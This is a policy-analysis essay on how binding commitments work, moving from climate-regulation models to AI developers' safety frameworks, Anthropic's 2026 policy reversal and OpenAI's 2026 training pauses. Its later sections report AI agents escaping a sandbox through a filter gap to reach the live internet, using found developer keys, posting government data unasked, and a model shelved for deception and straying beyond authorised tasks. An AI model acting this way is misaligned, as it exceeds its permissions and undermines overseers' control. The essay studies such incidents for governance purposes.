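The regulator does better still with an adjustment rule, a promise that states in advance how policy will change if specified facts change. An AI developer's if-then commitment has the same form. In the example, the best rule is

e* = 1 + ε/2.

The regulator promises abatement of 1.5 if the benefit proves high and 0.5 if it proves low. (Some abatement is worthwhile even without a climate benefit, because the new technology makes the first cuts profitable.) The industry cannot change ε, so under a perfectly binding rule, investing in cleaner technology no longer brings stricter policy. The industry expects average abatement of 1 and chooses t = 1. Jakob and Brunner show that such a rule achieves the best possible outcome, which a fixed target cannot do under uncertainty.

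An adjustment rule still needs a penalty for deviation, θ. At θ = 0, the regulator would ignore the rule just as it would ignore a fixed target. At θ = 2, the rule yields welfare of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the fixed target. With a rule, a higher θ is always better, because the regulator can keep its promise and still respond to the news.

Governments already use simple versions of such rules. Some renewable energy schemes automatically lower the subsidy for new plants once installations pass a set level. Existing plants keep their original subsidy, so investors know the adjustment will not reduce the income from plants they have already built.

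The result depends heavily on what triggers the adjustment. Suppose the uncertainty is about the cost of cutting emissions, which only the industry knows. If the regulator promised to tighten its policy when abatement proved cheap, it would recreate the ratchet, because investment in cleaner technology makes abatement cheaper. The industry would also have a reason to exaggerate its costs. A trigger works best if the firms it affects cannot influence or hide it.

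A vague rule has a similar weakness. A government that promises only to follow "the latest science" can tighten its policy because the industry has found cheaper technology, then say that the science has changed. Nemet, Jakob and colleagues, in *Addressing Policy Credibility Problems for Low-Carbon Investment*, found that countries' pledges under the UN climate convention differed greatly in precision. Nigeria's was ambitious but gave few specifics, whereas Mexico's was more modest but included quite detailed plans. More detailed plans give investors more to check, though detail alone does not make a government carry them out.

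Even a careful government cannot list everything it might learn over thirty years. Nemet and colleagues see promise in the convention's five-yearly review of pledges. With such a review, a government can respond to events that nobody foresaw. But unless it says in advance what evidence would lead to which change, each review gives investors another reason to wait.

Some models suggest that governments can do without an explicit rule. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019) considers a government that revises its cap as it learns, while firms can trade allowances across time, so allowance prices depend on the revisions firms expect. If firms predict these correctly and the government maximises welfare, an emissions trading system can achieve the best outcome, whereas a carbon tax cannot because it has no comparable link between today's price and future policy. This resembles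 the case of many small firms above, where a regulator with good aims did not need to bind itself. But investors doubt carbon prices largely because they do not expect future governments to maximise welfare. Under more realistic assumptions, the paper finds that the advantage shifts back towards a tax.

### When outsiders cannot check the facts

Jakob and Brunner's adjustment rule works if everyone can observe the shock. But often only the government knows how urgently it needs an exception. Amador, Werning and Angeletos study this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2005), using the example of a person who wants to restrict their own future spending. The person may have good reasons to spend more later, but will also be tempted to spend too much. A contract could allow only justified extra spending if an outsider could verify the need, but when only the person knows, they can claim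 the exception whenever they are tempted.

The best solution always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions this is the only restriction, and the person is free to save more. How much freedom to allow depends on how strong the temptation is compared with the variation in genuine need. Suppose there are two possible situations, normal times and an emergency, and spending is worth 25% more in the emergency. If the tempted person gives the future no more than 80% of the weight it deserves, the best restriction requires the same saving in both situations. Allowing more spending in an emergency would do more harm than good, because the person would claim an emergency too often.

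Arvaniti and Jaakkola (2025), in *Environmental policy in the presence of bias and uncertainty*, apply this reasoning to EU countries that take part in emissions trading and also invest in their own emission cuts. Each government will later learn φ, the weight it places on economic benefits relative to environmental damage. This averages 1, and no outsider can observe it. When the time comes, political pressure also makes the government count only a fraction β of the damage. If each country sets its own rule in advance, the best one is a minimum investment, set at what a government with weight φ* would choose under that pressure, where

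(average φ among governments at or above φ*)/φ* = 1/β.

Governments below φ* can choose freely, while those above it must meet the minimum. If φ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8, then φ* is 1 and the minimum binds half of all governments. If β is 0.9, it binds about 27% of them. If β is 0.5 or less, every government has to make the same investment. Inevitably, some governments above φ* invest more than would be best given their circumstances, and others invest less. If the whole EU agreed on a minimum, it would also have to consider the effect on allowance prices, and therefore on payments between countries that buy allowances and those that sell them.

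A government can have more freedom without being able to claim exceptions at will if someone can check the facts at a cost. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* examines a well-informed agent biased towards higher actions, such as a ministry that wants to spend too much. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The ministry can spend any amount up to the threshold, and if that is far too little, it can request an audit and receive the amount the facts justify. If audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only requests in the middle range. But the authority overseeing the ministry must then stick to decisions that it knows are inefficient after the audit, which is itself a commitment problem. If it cannot, the threshold with an escape clause is always best.

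*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how members of the World Trade Organization can set tariffs as they like below a negotiated cap, but must have their circumstances verified before they exceed it. A carbon price could have a similar floor. A government could raise the price freely but go below the floor only after an independent body had confirmed, for example, that estimates of climate damage had fallen by a stated amount. Verification may be harder than in trade, however, because experts disagree widely about climate damage, and investors would have to trust the body's judgement for decades.

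## What AI developers' safety thresholds commit them to

How tightly an if-then commitment binds an AI developer depends on its wording, who decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and who can rewrite the commitment.

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and many companies wrote their safety frameworks after it. Each signatory agreed to publish thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The signatories made no exception for what their rivals might do. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards, and the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

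Today's frameworks contain promises of four strengths. A company may promise to do something whatever its rivals do, promise to do it only if its rivals behave in a certain way, set itself a public goal and report its progress, or recommend a measure to the whole industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains all four. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

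| Strength of promise | Example from version 3.4 | What happens if Anthropic falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | It breaches the policy |
| Conditional on rivals | Delay a model that can automate AI research if Anthropic is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe | It breaches the policy, but only if it has clear evidence of its lead |
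| Public goal | Become better than outside testers at finding ways round its own safeguards | It reports that it missed the goal |
| Recommendation to the industry | Protect models against theft by state-backed teams | It discusses the shortfall in its risk report |

Most of the unconditional promises concern disclosure and procedure. Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

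### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic pays particular attention to models that can automate AI research, because they could speed up progress so much that other dangers would arrive very quickly. It has rewritten its threshold for such models several times. In March 2025 it set two levels, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic (2026) concluded on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

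Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI progress doubled or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. This is the more demanding test, since doubling research work does not necessarily double progress.

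Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A model can also meet it through a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase and make further acceleration likely. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

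Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold but AI tools kept it at ninefold, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with the shortage alone, since 3 × 3 = 9. This would not count as a dramatic acceleration, because progress would be no faster than before the shortage.

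Anthropic made this explicit in July, saying it wants to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and that steady progress may continue at the same pace. That aim is reasonable, but it means a company could owe half its progress to AI and remain below the threshold, unless its models could also replace its research staff. The test also relies on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

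Anthropic's own plan for models at this threshold is to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal testing of safeguards, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The plan does not include a pause, and Anthropic says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

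Anthropic recommends that the industry do much more. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The same should hold for malicious employees with full access, and the company's internal controls should bind even its chief executive. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Since AI systems may by then do much of the research behind these arguments, developers should also consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

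Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to this recommendation. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

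### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, which it describes in Appendix A of its policy. Both concern models that meet the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger either promise unless it also met that threshold.

In the first situation, Anthropic has developed such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in that case until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a long enough delay could end the promise by letting rivals catch up.

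In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose, however, that Anthropic has such a model and a competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to pause. The promises therefore leave out the case in which a pause would hurt the company most. They also leave out many uncertain cases, since Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

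In the appendix, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a more direct promise to stop. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

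For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have done in 2024. OpenAI reaches Critical if it has an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if a model speeds up research so much that, for several months, a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (perhaps four weeks). At that pace, OpenAI could produce three new generations in three months before it could confirm under the second test that it should have stopped. An earlier halt would depend on whether OpenAI judged that its agent outperformed human research scientists.

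The promise also doesn't specify what would end the halt. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it does not define what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when the current version came out, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI could therefore end the halt on fairly weak evidence of safety without breaking the literal terms of its promise.

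This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI judged its first Critical model by a framework it had already decided to change. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in preparation, and in November OpenAI's *Managing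 frontier AI risk* gave an overview of safeguards from research to release.

### Escape clauses

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggested an escape clause in its 2023 post *Responsible Scaling Policies*. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. But it should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that further scaling was no longer safe.

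OpenAI's competitor clause similarly allows it to lower its requirements in an area if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. This last condition provides little protection if the other company has hardly any safeguards.

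The two companies' clauses have opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements stand unless it can show that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has evidence of its own lead or its rivals' caution. When neither company knows much about its rivals, OpenAI should therefore keep its safeguards, while Anthropic is free to proceed. But if Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's AI systems high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing its contribution to that risk with others', it must describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

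### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, includes a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. The company responds mainly with stronger security and an internal review of the remaining risks. In the February 2025 version, it recommended some measures for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others had to act or what they had to do, so outsiders could not tell when the exception applied.

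Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" can release Meta from this promise once a rival has released a model with the same capability, because Meta's model would no longer be the only one that enables the scenario.

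xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits on how its models behave. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are much easier to check than a doubling of AI progress, but a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would still pass. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all judge their own models and can revise their frameworks.

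*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or at what capability they would pause development.

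The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since other industries have had decades to learn how their products fail. The comparison predates Anthropic's version 3.0. It also assesses what companies wrote, so a company could raise its score with a more detailed framework without becoming more likely to follow it. Still, the missing pause thresholds are a serious gap, because the frameworks grew out of a promise not to develop models whose risks were intolerable.

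### Goals that companies grade themselves

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out what the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to match or outperform all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September.

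This goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, which made it more precise than most safety thresholds. But Anthropic itself ran the comparison and declared the goal met. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI considers the Roadmap and the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it, so missing one should at least embarrass the company.

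The Roadmap also touches on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the October version that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development. It plans to publish a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has already proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends entirely on what the company believes, regardless of what rivals do.

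### Who decides and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risks from other developers, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

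OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can act without it. The board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the executive whom the promise to halt is meant to restrain can also approve changes to that promise, subject to reversal by the board. Neither company has to wait a fixed period before a change takes effect.

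*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving one person's view of Anthropic's rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The main wording of the earlier promise was unconditional, but these provisions weakened it.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and three of them changed or clarified the threshold for automated AI research. Some changes strengthened the policy, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. Others are harder to classify. A change to the threshold for new biological weapons, for example, lowered the amount of damage required but raised the level of capability. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could significantly help a team to cause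 far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in designing weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19.

A precise promise makes a failure easier to spot, which also gives a company a reason to loosen it. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed and less useful tests. The change may well have been an improvement. But the public could identify the missed deadline only because the original promise specified a number. A developer that promises a "strong argument" can lower its standard without changing the promise's wording.

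## What developers did when their promises were tested

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to publish a safety framework. In it, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Later that year, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training after incidents involving its agents.

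### How the promise to pause worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

Anthropic planned to test a model for the next level each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that just missed triggering a warning would therefore be tested again after growing fourfold, before it reached the roughly sixfold growth at which Anthropic expected danger.

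If a test set off the alarm before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume if closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing a new test and updating the policy. Otherwise it could not resume until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would tightly restrict access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

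Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's proposals, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

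In the second version, published in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception. As GovAI points out, a footnote now allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate if it lowered them.

### The reversal of February 2026

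Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved the company's most demanding safeguards for future models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it might relax if rivals were careless, and now starts from weaker ones.

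Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which whoever holds back alone loses out. The risk to the world depends on every developer's models. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic kept the quoted sentence when it revised the policy in April.

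Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a similar explanation for the decision. Semafor and others quoted him as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of the TIME article, the chief executive and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

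Another reason was that governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The last reason was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards at all. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged it "currently not possible" to protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its higher safety levels loosely, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

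### A first version to be revised

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says he always thought of the original policy as a "v1" that Anthropic would revise. He adds that he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable.

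Karnofsky says such policies were originally meant to push companies to develop safeguards quickly, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause without regulation behind it was "not a core goal". He argues that regulators could learn from a company's practices even if its commitments were not ironclad.

Karnofsky also thinks the old promise would have become harmful. As he read it, the promise would have required Anthropic to protect models at the next thresholds from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He expected that a company pausing alone, without compelling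 evidence of danger, would seem to be raising a false alarm.

GovAI reports another argument for the rewrite, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. This problem can arise whenever a company judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold. A larger penalty for breaking the promise gives the company more reason to keep it, but also more reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. This is a good argument against relying on Anthropic's own judgement, but a weaker one for dropping the pause, since an outside assessor would also reduce the incentive.

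### Whether it had been a commitment at all

Critics replied that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of the debate in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The critics he quotes include Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. When an Anthropic researcher wrote that the company was working out which firm commitments would have the most leverage, Habryka answered that nobody can work that out by making firm commitments and then replacing them.

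Habryka considers Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise, and argues that the company should now say it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it could not go back on its commitments, and that it is responsible for this. The evidence that its staff encouraged the impression is fairly strong. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the bold type on the second page. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times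 that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. His words can be read that way, but such a description would have been little help to the critic, who wanted to know when Anthropic would actually stop.

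Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, claimed that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible that Anthropic had also used it to attract investors, but could not confirm this.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered him. Thomas agreed that the policy played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He disputed the claim about regulation, saying the policy was meant to make if-then rules more likely to become law. He also said that he and many colleagues had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which "reflected pretty poor judgement". His admission is stronger evidence than the critics' recollections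 because he supports the new policy and had little to gain by making it. Thomas added that many staff knew of early discussions about such a rewrite as far back as January 2025. Outsiders therefore kept relying on the old wording for about a year while Anthropic was considering replacing it.

The two GovAI researchers who assessed the rewrite, writing in their own names, reacted negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a company probably attracts less scrutiny if it publishes a report admitting to high risk and carries on. They also fear that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their promises but not in publishing more about their risks.

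On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Its researchers had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

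Anthropic's reversal looks at least partly like time inconsistency, because the company made the promise when it required little sacrifice and withdrew it when its leaders could see that keeping it would soon require much more. Anthropic does seem to have learned something new about how difficult it is to test models for biological dangers. But it already knew about competition. In 2023 it had considered its rivals and refused to treat their models as an excuse except in an emergency, and METR published its suggested escape clause the same year. Ambiguous tests might justify a wider safety margin or a different threshold, but they do not by themselves explain why a pause should depend on what rivals do.

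### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Nine months before the reversal, Anthropic kept a narrower promise under the same policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a TIME report that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the company's ASL-3 protections. Evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons.

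Anthropic made this decision because of a published threshold and a cautious reading of the evidence. Karnofsky says the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not established that the model was dangerous, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep running costs down. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure other companies offering Claude ran the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have become as good at resisting misuse without something very much like the policy, though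 he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

The promise changed what Anthropic did, even though nobody outside could enforce it, and the company has kept these protections ever since. But Anthropic reported that it could introduce them "at reasonable costs", and it could keep the promise and still release the model, so this was a far easier test than a promise to pause for years would have been.

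Anthropic was also slow to keep a related promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It set some capability thresholds for ASL-4, but in February 2026 it still described its higher safety levels as largely undefined.

Not all of Anthropic's rivals took advantage of its caution. The company reports that some have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. But OpenAI had published its current framework, with its competitor clause, only a month before Anthropic acted.

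### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, according to Axios. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) instead dates the first halt to July. Condon links it to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that raised fears of the industry losing control of its systems.

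An incident therefore seems to have been the immediate cause. OpenAI's models were also approaching its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which may have made the company more cautious. But OpenAI did not place a model at that threshold until 1 September, so its published promise to halt development at Critical did not yet apply.

The second pause followed a more clearly documented failure. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent practising web searches during training reached a public chatbot service. The agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on the system that looks up internet addresses.

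OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. It depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. When the model did reach the internet, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further.

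Condon reports that the wider decision came on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents from the summer. In one, its agents found developer keys for accessing US Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. So OpenAI was under public pressure as well as facing a technical fault when it made the decision.

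OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days of suspension, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That figure fits the training run that OpenAI stopped first. If the wider pause began on 25 September, most of the affected work stopped for only about six days. OpenAI changed its practices before resuming and now trains its most capable models without live internet access.

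No published threshold explains the timing of the second pause, since OpenAI had placed its Astra model at Critical almost three weeks earlier. The safety case may have contributed to the pause, because it put in writing an assumption that later failed, which made the failure hard to deny. But OpenAI had not publicly promised to pause if the assumption failed, and it decided for itself when the problem was solved. It also had strong reasons to pause besides keeping its word, since another escape could have brought lawsuits or new regulation.

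Condon mentions no rival that stopped training at the same time, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a narrower step than halting training.

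### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

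OpenAI's decision to shelve the model was discretionary and made under internal standards. None of the thresholds in its published framework concerns deception, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the framework, or complained of a broken promise if OpenAI had gone ahead.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 first, on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI reported that the new Claude model scored a record 174 on its index of AI capabilities, compared with 169 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude. OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales of a better model and briefly lost first place, but it seems to have caught up quickly.

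These delays all lasted days to weeks. They show that developers will sometimes give up revenue or research time when they see a concrete problem that they expect to fix soon. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would stop for a year because a test result had reached a threshold and nobody yet knew how to make the model safe.

### Scores on less demanding promises

Few developers have had to decide whether to keep a promise to pause, but many have made other promises that apply every day. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights, letting outsiders report weaknesses and publishing what the models can do.

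*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments. The researchers turned each commitment into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that the companies met them. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

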